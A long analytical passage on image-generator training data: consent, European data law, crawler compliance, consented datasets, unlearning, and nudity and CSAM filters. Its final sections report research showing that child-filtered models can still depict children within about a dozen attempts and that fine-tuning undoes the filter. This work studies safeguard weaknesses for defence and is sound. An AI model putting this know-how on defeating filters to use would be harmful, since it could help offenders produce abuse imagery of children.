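Hong and colleagues could not establish whether any popular commercial model had used CommonPool. People had downloaded the DataComp datasets, including CommonPool and its smaller subsets, more than two million times. The curators intended CommonPool for research, but its licence permits commercial use.

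Companies' voluntary reports fill only part of the gap. A count of abuse images is hard to interpret without the number of images scanned, the threshold for a match and the share that people confirmed. Amazon published its confirmed total only after a senator wrote to it, and its scans covered "billions" of items, which is too vague to calculate a rate. Even less is known about the training data of older models. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, told Bloomberg that many developers had begun asking for help with cleaning their datasets only in the past year. Some models still in use may therefore have been trained on datasets that nobody checked.

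The companies' replies to Bloomberg contain no comparable information about intimate images or ordinary photographs, because their scans look for CSAM. A woman whose former partner posted her pictures, or a parent who once kept a family blog, usually cannot find out whether a commercial model was trained on those images.

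## Consent to being used in training data

People who cannot find out whether a developer used their pictures cannot have agreed to that use. Publishing a picture does not amount to permission on any normal account of consent, though developers can argue that it does. They have a much stronger argument, at least in Europe, that the law lets them train on pictures without permission.

### What makes consent valid

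*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) traces the modern idea of consent to medicine, where a patient must be capable of deciding, understand what the doctor proposes, and agree without pressure. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, also requires consent to be specific to each purpose, given by a clear affirmative act, and possible to withdraw at any time.

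Scraping, the automated copying of web pages, does not obtain informed, specific, voluntary or revocable consent. The people pictured receive no notice, and some don't know that their pictures are online at all. Someone who posted a photograph for friends in 2015 did not agree to its use in training an image generator. Nobody offered these people a choice. Where a platform's terms of service mention AI training, the only way to refuse may be to leave the platform. Deleting the original picture does not delete copies that others have already downloaded.

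*Excavating “Excavating AI”* (2020), a critique of an exhibition of photographs from research datasets, argues that informed consent is meaningless unless it is obtained beforehand. It also points out that the makers of three older face collections had obtained consent from the people shown, on condition that later users kept to agreed terms. Researchers therefore knew how to get consent before web-scale collection made it impractical.

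### Uploader, copyright owner and person pictured

The CommonPool audit showed that a photograph's copyright owner, its uploader and the person in it may be three different people. A licence from the copyright owner permits copying but does not settle the privacy rights of the person shown. This matters most for intimate pictures. A man who photographed his partner may own the copyright, so a developer that asked only copyright owners would not ask her. If she took the picture herself, she owns the copyright, but he may have uploaded it.

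Even careful researchers can mistake the publication of a photograph for consent to its use. For their test with child actors, Creţu and colleagues took photographs from the children's public social media profiles, believing at the time that publication there indicated the child's consent. They later considered whether they should have bought posed stock photographs instead. They write that ideally they would have sought consent from both the child and a parent, probably using children who were not famous. Their research aimed to protect children, which may justify some use of public pictures without consent.

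### Whether anyone can consent to unknown outputs

Pistilli and Trevelin, who work at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argue that asking people for permission before training on their data would not be enough. Valid consent requires people to understand what they are permitting, but a generator can produce an endless variety of outputs, and even its developers cannot predict them all. Someone may therefore agree to training on their data without meaningfully agreeing to what the model later produces. Their example is a voice actor who records audiobooks and whose synthetic voice could later deliver hate speech or endorse a politician.

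They call this the scope problem and add two more. The *temporality problem* is that a person consents at one moment, but a model's effects continue through later versions and copies, and its outputs may become training data for other models. The *autonomy trap* is that a free choice can reduce a person's later freedom, for instance by helping to create a synthetic double that behaves in ways the person would reject.

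The narrow version of the argument, that agreeing to training is not agreeing to appear in a sexual image, is convincing, since agreeing to be photographed doesn't imply that either. The broader claim, that nobody can validly consent to training at all, depends on how much a person has to foresee. Someone who sells a stock photograph of themselves doesn't know every advertisement that will use it, but few people would call the sale invalid if the contract described the kinds of use and the main risks. Pistilli and Trevelin also argue that each person's data helps a model generate content resembling that person. This concern is serious for a celebrity or a voice actor but weaker for a private person with three holiday pictures among billions, since Verma and colleagues' estimate suggests that a model needs hundreds of images to learn a face.

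### Narrower permissions and collective agreements

Developers could address the scope problem by asking for narrower consent. A person could permit research but not commercial use, or any use except generating sexual content. Such conditions work only if someone can enforce them, and a developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its ability to enforce them.

*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that rights holders record what they allow, and that a software agent compare each user's request with those conditions before the model responds. The paper develops this proposal for music, where ownership records already exist. A similar check could let a performer permit some images and forbid others. But it would need a hosted model, and the system would have to assume that anyone who had never registered conditions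 had refused.

Individuals also have little bargaining power against a large developer, which is the argument for negotiating together. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has reached agreements with two AI voice companies that let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how the companies use their voices. Pistilli and Trevelin consider it unclear how much protection this gives. Sex workers have tried the same approach with fewer legal and financial resources. Salon's *Sex workers are fighting to own their likenesses in an AI world* (2026) describes a union drive at Sheri's Ranch, a legal brothel in Nevada, in which control over likenesses was an issue. According to Salon, the brothel fired a worker, Genevieve Dahl, for supporting the union. Such agreements bind only the companies that sign them, so they cannot stop others from scraping a performer's pictures.

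### Training without consent under European law

Under the GDPR, consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published draft guidance for companies that scrape the web. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) conclude that consent is most probably not available as a ground, because a scraper has no relationship with the people concerned and usually cannot identify them all. Companies more often rely on *legitimate interest*, which has three conditions:

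1. The company or a third party has a lawful, clearly stated and real interest.
2. It needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and no less intrusive method would work equally well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest.

A company that scraped photographs to build a nudification tool would probably fail the first step of the GDPR's legitimate interests test, since its purpose would be unlawful in many places. Developers of general image generators have the most difficulty with the third step, which weighs their interests against those of the people whose data they use. The European Data Protection Board counts deepfakes among the possible harms to those people, and it gives weight to whether they could reasonably expect the use. Someone can expect scraping when posting on an open platform that warns of it, but not on one that prohibits it.

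Two of the EDPB's examples show that a developer's ability to rely on legitimate interest depends heavily on its safeguards. A company that collects public voice recordings for a voice generator cannot rely on it if the company does nothing to protect the data or limit malicious reuse. A company building a text generator may generally rely on it if the company uses only material that people have clearly made public, honours copyright objections, limits memorisation and harmful outputs, and helps people exercise their rights. The guidelines include no matching example for photographs. By the same reasoning, a developer that trained on pictures of people and took no steps against sexual misuse would be in much the same position as the voice company.

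These rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that AI training can rely on legitimate interest. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states rejected the idea in their April 2026 draft, but on 21 October they agreed on a negotiating position that includes it. The proposal is not yet law, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

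The think tank CERRE welcomes the change in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) as an end to legal uncertainty that has held back European developers. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* (2026) that companies could use decades of personal data without asking anyone, and that the promised safeguards only repeat existing duties. noyb also argues that the text would make such processing automatically lawful. KIberblick disagrees, because the new article refers to the existing legitimate-interest rule, which includes the balancing test. KIberblick's reading fits the reported wording better, but the change would still strengthen the position of a company defending its training.

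The right to object has also weakened during the negotiations. The Commission proposed an unconditional right, according to a Council of the EU summary. The member states' version relies on the GDPR's general right to object, which requires people to give reasons relating to their own situation.

### Sexual data and children

The GDPR prohibits the use of data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation unless a special exception applies. A picture of an identifiable person having sex almost certainly counts as such data, but it is less clear whether a simple nude does. Explicit consent is one exception. Another covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, which might apply to a performer's own published videos but not to pictures that a former partner leaked. A developer relying on either exception also needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data.

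A scraper will inevitably collect some sensitive data by accident. The EDPB suggests that developers may be helped by a 2019 court ruling, which held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine within the limits of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. By analogy, a developer might avoid breaking the law if it collected sensitive data only incidentally, filtered for it beforehand, deleted whatever it later found, and prevented the model from revealing the rest. The EDPB stresses that this is not a general exemption. The reasoning could hardly cover a collection assembled for its nudes. A developer that knowingly kept pictures a classifier had labelled as probably sexual would also struggle to call them incidental.

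The member states' proposal has a similar exception. Companies could not deliberately collect sensitive data for training and would have to delete any they found. If deletion were technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties.

The balancing test gives extra weight to children's interests, and the EDPB tells developers to exclude sites that mainly minors use. This exclusion doesn't cover many of the places where children's pictures appear, such as the family blogs and news stories found in audits of public datasets. A parent's agreement to a news photograph covers that publication, and the child may take a different view of AI training once old enough to understand it.

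### Opting in, opting out and signals to crawlers

An opt-in system lets a developer use a picture only after someone agrees, while an opt-out system allows its use until someone objects and so includes people who never hear of the system. The EDPB recommends opt-out lists that people can join before collection begins, by giving details that identify them on particular websites. It treats these lists as a way to reduce harm, not as consent. They do little to help a woman who doesn't know where someone has posted her pictures.

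The most common form of objection works at the level of a whole website. A site's owner can publish a short text file called robots.txt to ask named crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away from some or all of the site. The file cannot block a crawler that ignores it. An older form of the request covers all crawling. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) explains that the internet company Cloudflare has introduced a line that lets owners state separate preferences for search, use in AI answers and AI training. The paper also reviews earlier measurements, which found that restrictions on AI crawlers rose quickly in 2023 and 2024 and then more slowly.

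Whether crawlers obey depends on the crawler and on the request. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested this by changing the instructions and recording what crawlers did. When a site forbids all access, a well-behaved crawler should read the robots.txt file and nothing else, so the researchers could calculate:

compliance = requests for robots.txt ÷ all requests

A score of 1 means perfect compliance, and a crawler that reads the file once and then takes nine pages scores 0.1. Compliance fell as the instructions became stricter, with crawlers following instructions to slow down more than instructions to leave. Crawlers for search-engine marketing complied most, closely followed by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, although individual crawlers differed widely. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises earlier studies with broadly similar findings. One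 found moderate compliance among AI crawlers, with some violations by programs that falsely used another crawler's name. Another found that the major AI crawlers generally followed robots.txt but that few sites had adopted newer signals aimed specifically at AI.

These results are better than AI companies' reputation might suggest, but they measure compliance with website owners' wishes. The person in a photograph usually controls neither the site nor its robots.txt file. A site that allows crawlers may host pictures of people who would object, and the EDPB states that a missing robots.txt file does not amount to consent. A restriction added in 2023 also came too late to keep a site out of CommonPool.

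### What a consent-based dataset costs

Sony AI tried to collect pictures of people with their consent for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which it released in November 2025. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that it contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people. Developers use it to test whether their systems work equally well for different groups, and its terms forbid training on it except to detect or reduce bias.

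Contractors recruited the participants, who photographed themselves or submitted existing pictures. Everyone signed a consent form, including the second person in pictures of two people. Staff obscured the bodies of bystanders and removed names, addresses and similar details. They also searched the web for copies of the pictures, in case someone had submitted scraped photographs of other people, and checked the collection against known CSAM. Participants earned at least the minimum wage of the country where they lived. They learned beforehand that outsiders might misuse their public pictures, for example to make deepfakes. Knowing this made their consent better informed but did not mean they agreed to deepfakes.

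Participants can also ask Sony to remove some or all of their data and still keep the payment. Sony aims to handle each request within 30 days. It then publishes a new version of the dataset and emails everyone who downloaded the old one, asking them to delete it. Sony can contact them because users have to register. However, it cannot verify that they delete their copies, and participants accepted that withdrawal would not affect technology that others had already derived from their data.

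Collecting the FHIBE pictures cost about $308,500, or $30 each. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000, bringing the total to about $74 per picture, excluding pay for the 25 Sony staff who worked on the project. At $30 a picture, a set of 50 million would cost $1.5 billion, and one the size of LAION-5B (5.85 billion links) would cost about $175 billion. These figures overstate the cost of a training set, since many training pictures contain no people and FHIBE required unusually detailed labels. Larger projects could also reuse the forms and software. Still, consent on this model looks affordable for thousands or perhaps millions of pictures, but not billions.

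Alice Xiang, who led the FHIBE project, said in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that it took three years, or about five including earlier research. She hopes developers will learn to train on smaller datasets while ethical collection becomes cheaper, so that the two "meet in the middle". Nobody has trained a generator on FHIBE, so it cannot show whether that will happen.

Sony also avoided the hardest cases by banning nudity and excluding children, the latter because of the complications for their privacy and rights. It excluded residents of four US states, probably because of their privacy laws, and gave applicants an English test because all the project materials were in English. A generator trained only on pictures collected under these rules would have no examples of children or nude bodies, so it would lack both concepts that combine in CSAM.

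### Performers' bodies and the tools that detect nudity

Many of the nude images used to train nudification tools show people who work in the sex industry. In the face-swapped videos of 2017, a performer's body appeared under somebody else's face. 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can’t Leave Sex Workers Behind* therefore argues that every deepfake involves at least two people. According to MIT Technology Review, newer generators are trained on performers' bodies to produce realistic shapes and movement, usually without leaving any identifiable trace of the performers in the output.

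This makes most performers data subjects rather than depicted persons, so laws that protect identifiable people in images may not help them. They can still be harmed, because they lose income if generated material replaces theirs and because their work helps other people abuse strangers. Some become depicted persons as well. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* points out that fake images of a particular sex worker let people get something close to what she sells without paying her. Performers agreed to publication, sometimes under contracts that gave a studio the rights, but selling a film to viewers does not imply consent to any of this. According to nss magazine, a growing number ask for contract clauses against AI training. These clauses can restrain the studio, but not someone who scrapes the film from a pirate site.

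Researchers have used sexual images without consent too. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, found pictures taken up women's skirts and voyeuristic beach photographs in ImageNet, a collection that had become a standard test for image recognition. ImageNet's makers were not trying to collect nudity, but people who build nudity classifiers have to, because the software needs examples to learn from. *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023) uses three public collections, including NudeNet, in which the Canadian Centre for Child Protection later found abuse images. The collections sort pictures into categories such as "safe", "sexy" and "nude", and none records whether the person pictured agreed.

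A safeguard that keeps sexual images out of a generator may therefore depend on pictures of people who never agreed to help build it. Developers could instead train the classifier on photographs of paid, consenting adults, since it needs far fewer pictures than a generator does. A classifier produces no images and may spare many others from abuse, which would be a good argument for using unconsented pictures if there were no such alternative. At FHIBE's collection cost, 50,000 photographs would come to about $1.5 million. Adult performers would rightly charge more for nudity than Sony paid for ordinary snapshots, but a large company could afford that, and several could share the dataset. Lloyd Richardson, the Canadian Centre's director of technology, called the presence of known abuse images in such datasets "largely preventable" in Unpublished's *Dataset used to train AI models contains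 child sex abuse images* (2025). Much of the unconsented adult material is also largely preventable. Commissioning sexual images of children would be unacceptable whatever the payment or consent form, so classifiers for CSAM need a separate arrangement with bodies that may lawfully hold such material.

### Why withdrawal is hard after training

Deleting a picture from a dataset leaves a trained model unchanged, and the way a model learns makes the picture's effect hard to remove. At each step of training, a program calculates:

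new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient is a list showing how a small change in each weight would change the error on the current batch of pictures. One picture can slightly alter millions of weights. Those altered weights then affect the gradient for the next batch, and so on to the end of training. The picture's contribution becomes mixed with the other pictures' contributions, so the developer has no separate part of the file to remove.

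The certain remedy is to retrain the model without the picture, which costs nearly as much as the original training. In 2024 the French privacy regulator recommended that developers who still have their training data retrain periodically where this is not disproportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that this is practical, especially for open models that no company is paying for.

A method called SISA reduces the retraining needed when someone withdraws their data. Before training, the developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, then trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model trained on that person's data, starting from a copy saved before the data was used. This cuts the work to a twentieth or less, but each model learns from only a twentieth of the images, which is a serious drawback for an image generator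 because it needs variety to combine concepts well. Other methods alter a finished model directly, but they give less certainty that the person's data no longer influences it.

The person also has to show the developer what to remove. Under the GDPR, a company that cannot identify the people in its data does not have to gather more information just to answer their requests, so they may have to supply the identifying details themselves. A woman trying to withdraw an intimate picture may therefore have to send the company the picture or a link to it.

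For most people, successfully withdrawing their pictures from the training data would change the model very little, because those pictures had little influence on it, and would not protect them from editing tools. The practical benefit is greatest for people whose images appear many times in the data, since a model might reproduce those images. Others may still reasonably object to a company profiting from an intimate picture, however small its effect on the model. If the company has already published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep using the old version, even after the company completely retrains the model.

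## Filtering the training data

The best time to exclude a picture is before training, because its influence is hard to remove from a trained model. Developers do this with filters, programs that scan a dataset and remove what they flag. The narrowest filters look for copies of known abuse images, and the broadest remove every picture of a child or a naked body. Broader filters miss fewer harmful images, but they discard more harmless ones and change what the model can draw.

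### Known images and suspicious words

With a strict threshold, hash matching against lists of known CSAM rarely flags a harmless picture, so a developer loses almost no data by using it. But it misses abuse images that no analyst has found yet, and it doesn't protect most adults whose intimate images were leaked, because lists of CSAM don't include their pictures.

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects AI companies' own accounts of how they clean their data. Google said it used hashes and classifiers, and that it had found some CSAM in its training sets in 2025. Anthropic was still setting up hash matching. Meta said it filtered everything for CSAM except datasets that people had fully reviewed and material from platforms that appeared to screen for CSAM themselves. The exception for platforms is risky, since the audit of LAION-5B traced some abuse images to mainstream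 social media.

Keyword rules search an image's caption, not the image itself. They are fast and cheap to run, but they depend on accurate captions. Creţu and colleagues tested how well such rules find ordinary pictures of children, using 10,000 captioned web images of people that annotators had labelled by hand. Searching for "child" and "children" found only 11% of the pictures that showed a child. A list of 211 related words found about 40%, and a list of 556 found 46%. Searching for parts of words catches more variants but also produces false matches, such as "celebration" for "brat". Even a large language model that read the captions found only 59%.

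Filtering by captions alone would leave about four in ten pictures of children in the dataset. Keyword rules probably miss a larger share of abuse images, because the people who post them have a reason to avoid obvious words.

### Nudity scores and where to set the threshold

Developers can also use a classifier to score the pictures themselves for nudity and remove those above a threshold. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2, an open-weight image generator it released in November 2022. Its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* says the company started from a part of LAION-5B chosen for visual appeal and used LAION's own scores to remove adult content. In The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, explains that an open model cannot safely contain both children and sexual content: "So get rid of the kids or get rid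 of the NSFW." (NSFW, "not safe for work", means sexual or otherwise explicit material.) Some users called the filtering censorship. Mostaque replied that they could restore sexual content by fine-tuning the model.

The new version also made celebrities harder to depict. Fortune (2022) reports that Mostaque attributed this to a change of text encoder. The previous encoder had been trained on data that included many celebrities, while the new one had not. A developer who filters only the images can therefore miss knowledge that enters the system through another component.

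The company soon changed its threshold. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card* describes a first stage of further training that used only pictures with a score of up to 0.1, followed by a longer stage with a limit of 0.98. The first limit excludes any picture that the classifier rates as more than 10% likely to be unsafe, which probably includes many ordinary pictures of people, while the second excludes only those rated almost certain to be unsafe. The model card does not give the number of sexual images that each limit let through. Creţu and colleagues note that later researchers found that models in the Stable Diffusion 2 series could still generate sexually explicit images.

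OpenAI had filtered the data for DALL-E 2, a hosted image generator, earlier in 2022. It trained classifiers to detect sexual and violent images, starting with a few hundred examples of what to remove and what to keep. To reduce false alarms, people labelled images that the classifiers had flagged. To find images the classifiers were missing, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which sexual or violent images they tended to miss, and searched the full collection for similar ones. People labelled those too, and OpenAI repeated the process.

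OpenAI then set a low threshold for removal and cut about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images. Most of the removed images did not break its rules. The company accepted this loss because a developer can always train a model on more material later, but removing what it has already learned is much harder. That argument suits a hosted model, where only the developer can decide what to add. To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit content when prompted for it.

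Nudity filters can also miss child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Portnoff and Simpson point out that CSAM often differs from other nude images, for instance in its low production quality and in efforts to hide where it was made. Some exploitative pictures of children contain no nudity. Mistral AI, a French developer, reported that it had checked 100% of its datasets for abuse material, but according to a footnote, that figure refers to its filter for sexual content. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) therefore advises developers to use tools made specifically to detect CSAM, along with expert review.

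### What filters do to everyone else

After OpenAI filtered its training data, the model trained on the filtered data almost always drew "a ceo" as a man. The unfiltered model had also favoured men, but less strongly. To find out why, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The word "woman" had become 14% less frequent, and "man" only 6%. The company suspected this was because the web shows women in sexual contexts more often than men, and because the classifier may also have been more likely to label a picture of a woman as sexual.

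Its remedy was to make some of the remaining pictures count for more during training. A second classifier looked at each picture and estimated whether it was more typical of the unfiltered or the filtered dataset:

weight = P(unfiltered | picture) ÷ P(filtered | picture)

If a picture has a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered set, its weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and the program multiplies the model's error on that picture by 4. This has much the same effect as showing the model the picture four times. With these weights, the frequencies of both "man" and "woman" came within about 1% of their original values.

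The correction restores proportions but not variety, because ten pictures of women at work still show only ten scenes when each is counted twice. Sethi and colleagues' experiments with simple shapes suggest that variety matters more than the number of pictures. OpenAI loosened the filter for its next model. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* says this increased the training data and reduced the bias against generating women. Some of the extra pictures were presumably sexual, so the company relied more on checks other than the filter.

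Filters meant only to improve quality can exclude some groups more than others. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) used the CommonPool dataset to examine the common practice of discarding pictures whose captions fit them poorly. The filter more often excluded data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men, and it favoured data from Western countries. Some of these groups were underrepresented even before filtering. Similar bias in an abuse filter would leave some children less protected. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) warns that a tool might find abuse images of light-skinned children more reliably than those of dark-skinned children, and advises developers to measure performance for each group.

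Removing near-duplicates had fewer drawbacks. OpenAI prompted an early model with 50,000 captions from its training data and found a few hundred near-copies of training images, all of which had close duplicates in the dataset. After the company removed duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data, the same test produced no copies, and people slightly preferred the new model's pictures. Removing duplicates reduces the risk that a model will reproduce a survivor's abuse images that appear repeatedly online, even if a CSAM filter missed them all.

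### The advice to keep two kinds of picture apart

None of these filters is designed to stop a model from combining ordinary pictures of children with lawful sexual images of adults. In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that promotes responsible technology, published advice on this problem as part of the Safety by Design initiative. In its guide, Thorn asks developers of open models to make "best efforts" to keep pictures, videos and voices of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. It asks developers of software that makes actors look younger to use no adult sexual content.

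A developer can follow the advice by removing either sexual images or images of children. Removing sexual images also makes it harder to produce NCII of adults, which removing images of children does not. But it leaves the model unable to generate lawful nudes, and "sexually explicit conduct" is hard to define precisely, which is one reason Creţu and colleagues chose to test removing images of children.

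Nine companies pledged to follow the initiative's principles when Thorn (2024) announced them: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Amazon and Invoke had joined by the time Thorn (2025) reported on progress. The shared pledge is looser than the guide because it commits companies to "addressing the risk" of training data that contains images of children alongside adult sexual content, without saying how. Meta (2024) added that it would apply the principles "as appropriate". Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* goes further by promising to separate the two kinds of image.

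The companies' first annual accounts contain little evidence that they separate sexual content from depictions of children. Among the companies whose data practices Portnoff and Simpson describe, only Metaphysic, which makes visual effects for film studios, says it does this. It says its detector for sexual content is about 95% accurate and its tools for estimating age are less accurate. Its task is also unusually easy, because studios supply its data with the consent of the people shown and staff review every item.

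Mistral removes nudity from its training images, and Anthropic had begun to filter sexual content from images it collected on the web. Either measure could have an effect similar to separation, but neither company offered its own image generator in the period covered. Mistral relied on one from Black Forest Labs, which did not make the pledge. Civitai and Invoke train no models of their own. Google, Meta and OpenAI describe removing CSAM or harmful content in general, and Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI refer to their own transparency reports. Thorn did not check any of the companies' statements.

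Thorn concluded in October 2025 that removing CSAM was not enough and that more companies needed a plan for the risk of combination. It also wanted developers to clean the data for open-weight models as thoroughly as for hosted ones. The engineering association IEEE approved a project in March 2024 to turn the advice into a recommended practice, and in September 2025 its working group voted to send a draft to ballot. Outside auditors could check companies against such a standard, but it would not show whether separation works.

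### Measuring security as a game

Creţu and colleagues (December 2025) were the first to assess whether filtering children out of training data prevents a model from generating CSAM. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

In concept filtering, a concept is a property that a picture either has or lacks, such as showing a person under 18. The developer chooses an unwanted concept, here CSAM, and removes every picture that shows one or more related concepts, so that generating the unwanted one becomes very difficult. The definition of a child includes paintings, sculptures and pictures of only part of the body, since a model can learn from those as well.

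The most drastic filter would remove all images of people from the training data. GLIDE describes a model trained this way, and attempts to make it generate images of people, harmful or harmless, failed. Few users would want such a model, so the practical question is whether a narrower filter is enough.

To measure that, Creţu and colleagues borrow an idea from cryptography and treat security as a game between the developer and someone who wants a forbidden image:

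1. The user may alter the model, if the form of release allows it.
2. The user chooses a prompt, and the program supplies random starting noise.
3. The model generates a picture.
4. A judge decides whether the picture has everything the user wanted. If so, the user wins.

Offenders may want a photographic style, a particular apparent age or the likeness of a real child. Filtering the training data can therefore help even if the model still produces images that legally count as CSAM, as long as offenders find them useless.

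Nobody can try every possible prompt, so no test can prove that a model is safe. Researchers can instead estimate how many attempts a given approach needs. For independent attempts with a success rate of *r*, this is the smallest whole number *n* that gives a chance of success of at least α:

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ ≥ α

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(1 − α) ÷ ln(1 − *r*). If α is 0.95 and half of all attempts succeed on an unfiltered model, ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.5) is 4.3, so the user needs 5 attempts. If filtering cuts the success rate to one in twenty, the result is 58.4, so the user needs 59. The filter prevents nine-tenths of successes, but the user can make the 54 extra attempts in a few minutes at several seconds per picture.

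Time is a more meaningful standard. Creţu and colleagues call a model secure against a given approach if the time needed to alter it and make *n* attempts exceeds a limit the developer chooses, such as 20 years. At ten seconds per picture, 20 years allows about 63 million attempts, so the success rate would have to be below about one in 21 million. For a hosted model that users cannot alter, security depends on making *n* enormous. For an open-weight model, altering it would also have to take about as much effort as training a new one, but fine-tuning takes far less.

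### Finding every child

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 methods of finding the pictures a concept filter should remove, including software that estimates age from faces, models that answer questions about a picture, and the caption searches described above. They used the 10,000 labelled pictures, which came from the public dataset CC3M, and another 2,000 from LAION-Face, a collection of web pictures with faces.

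The best method combined a model that examined both picture and caption with the longest word list. On the CC3M sample, it found 93.9% of the pictures showing children but wrongly flagged 35% of those without a child. On the LAION-Face sample, another combination found 92.4%, with 13% false alarms, but applying it to the full dataset would have taken almost 33 years at the speed measured. The researchers used the first method on LAION-Face too, where it found 87%.

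The number of pictures of children that a filter leaves in the dataset matters more than its detection rate. If 7% of pictures showed a child, as in CC3M, a dataset of about 1.4 billion pictures would include 100 million pictures of children. The best filter, which detects 94% of them, would leave 6 million. If it removed 27% of all pictures, as it did on CC3M, it would also discard nearly 400 million, about three-quarters of them without a child. A lower threshold could find more pictures of children, but only by discarding still more of the others.

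Human reviewers could do better, but checking billions of pictures would be very expensive. Creţu and colleagues suggest studying which pictures of children contribute most to the dangerous capability. If pictures that show children only as distant figures in a crowd contribute little, for example, developers could concentrate on finding the others.

### What the filtered models could still draw

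The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on the two datasets, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million pictures. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on those left after filtering. They kept the training settings, the order of the pictures and the random numbers as similar as possible, so that differences between the two models would come from the filter. They reused an existing text encoder and trained only the main network, which is normal industry practice.

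The researchers asked the models for pictures of a child wearing glasses, as a lawful stand-in for CSAM. People recruited online then rated how confident they were that each picture showed such a child. A picture counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

Filtering made these pictures significantly harder to produce, but Creţu and colleagues estimate that a user would still need only 7 to 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success, depending on the dataset and the approach. Even the upper figure implies a success rate of about 22% per attempt. The larger dataset required fewer attempts, although it was still tiny by commercial standards. The researchers expect filtering to be even less effective for models trained on billions of pictures, because more pictures of children would remain in the data and the models would combine concepts better.

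The filter had a larger effect on apparent age. Raters judged the children in the unfiltered models' pictures to be about seven and a half on average, and those in the filtered models' pictures to be about 14 or 15. After accounting for differences in style and quality, the gap was at least six years. For some requests, the filtered models also produced more drawings and doll-like figures. This doesn't make the output lawful, because a 15-year-old is still a child. But a model that has trouble depicting young children may be less useful to some offenders.

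Fine-tuning undid most of this. Afterwards, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones, and the age gap shrank to about three years. The researchers' test with the cartoon creature showed that a better detector would not solve the problem. They conclude that current methods of filtering out children give limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones.

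"None" is fair for offenders as a group. The IWF's analysts have seen them share altered models, so only one of them needs to do the fine-tuning. The word is slightly too strong for someone who uses a downloaded model unchanged, because that person faces the same modest obstacle as the user of a hosted model.

### Playgrounds and mothers

Filtering out pictures of children also removes whatever else those pictures show. Creţu and colleagues asked each model for 50 pictures each of a playground, a woman and a mother. The filtered model trained on LAION-Face had more trouble with playgrounds, probably because every picture in that dataset includes a face and most faces at playgrounds belong to children. The CC3M model had no such trouble, because more than half of its dataset shows no people and enough pictures of empty playgrounds remained.

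Both filtered models could still generate images of mothers, but the mothers looked older. On LAION-Face, women and mothers also came out more often as paintings or other stylised images. The researchers noticed more mothers with head coverings, though they did not measure this. A standard score for image quality barely reflected these changes because it averages over many subjects, so a developer who looked only at that score could conclude that the filter had done no harm.

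The researchers then tried filters with fewer false alarms, to see whether discarding too many harmless pictures had caused the damage. On LAION-Face, these filters fixed the problems with the mothers' ages and the stylised women, but on CC3M they created new problems, including fewer recognisable playgrounds. Larger datasets should make subjects like playgrounds easier to draw, because more examples will remain after filtering. They won't necessarily correct a skew in who appears, since that depends on the proportions that remain.

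These drawbacks are small compared with the harm of CSAM, and a developer might reasonably accept them if the filter worked, but they are harder to justify if a user can defeat it in a dozen attempts.

### How well glasses stand in for abuse

The experiment gives good evidence that the filtered models could still depict children. The filter was supposed to remove that ability, which can be tested without abuse imagery. The evidence that the models could use this ability to produce CSAM is weaker.

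The test pictures all included faces, and many showed nothing below the neck. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test poses or pictures without faces, both of which may matter to offenders. Some children wear glasses in ordinary photographs, and the filter probably missed some of those pictures. The filtered models may have learned the combination directly from them instead of assembling it from parts. A developer who removed all known CSAM would leave far fewer direct examples of abuse, which could make the real task harder than the test.

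Other differences have the opposite effect. Commercial models learn from far more data than these small models and are much better at combining concepts. Offenders also keep trying beyond the fixed number of pictures at which a test stops, and they can learn from each failure, whereas the formula assumes that attempts are independent.

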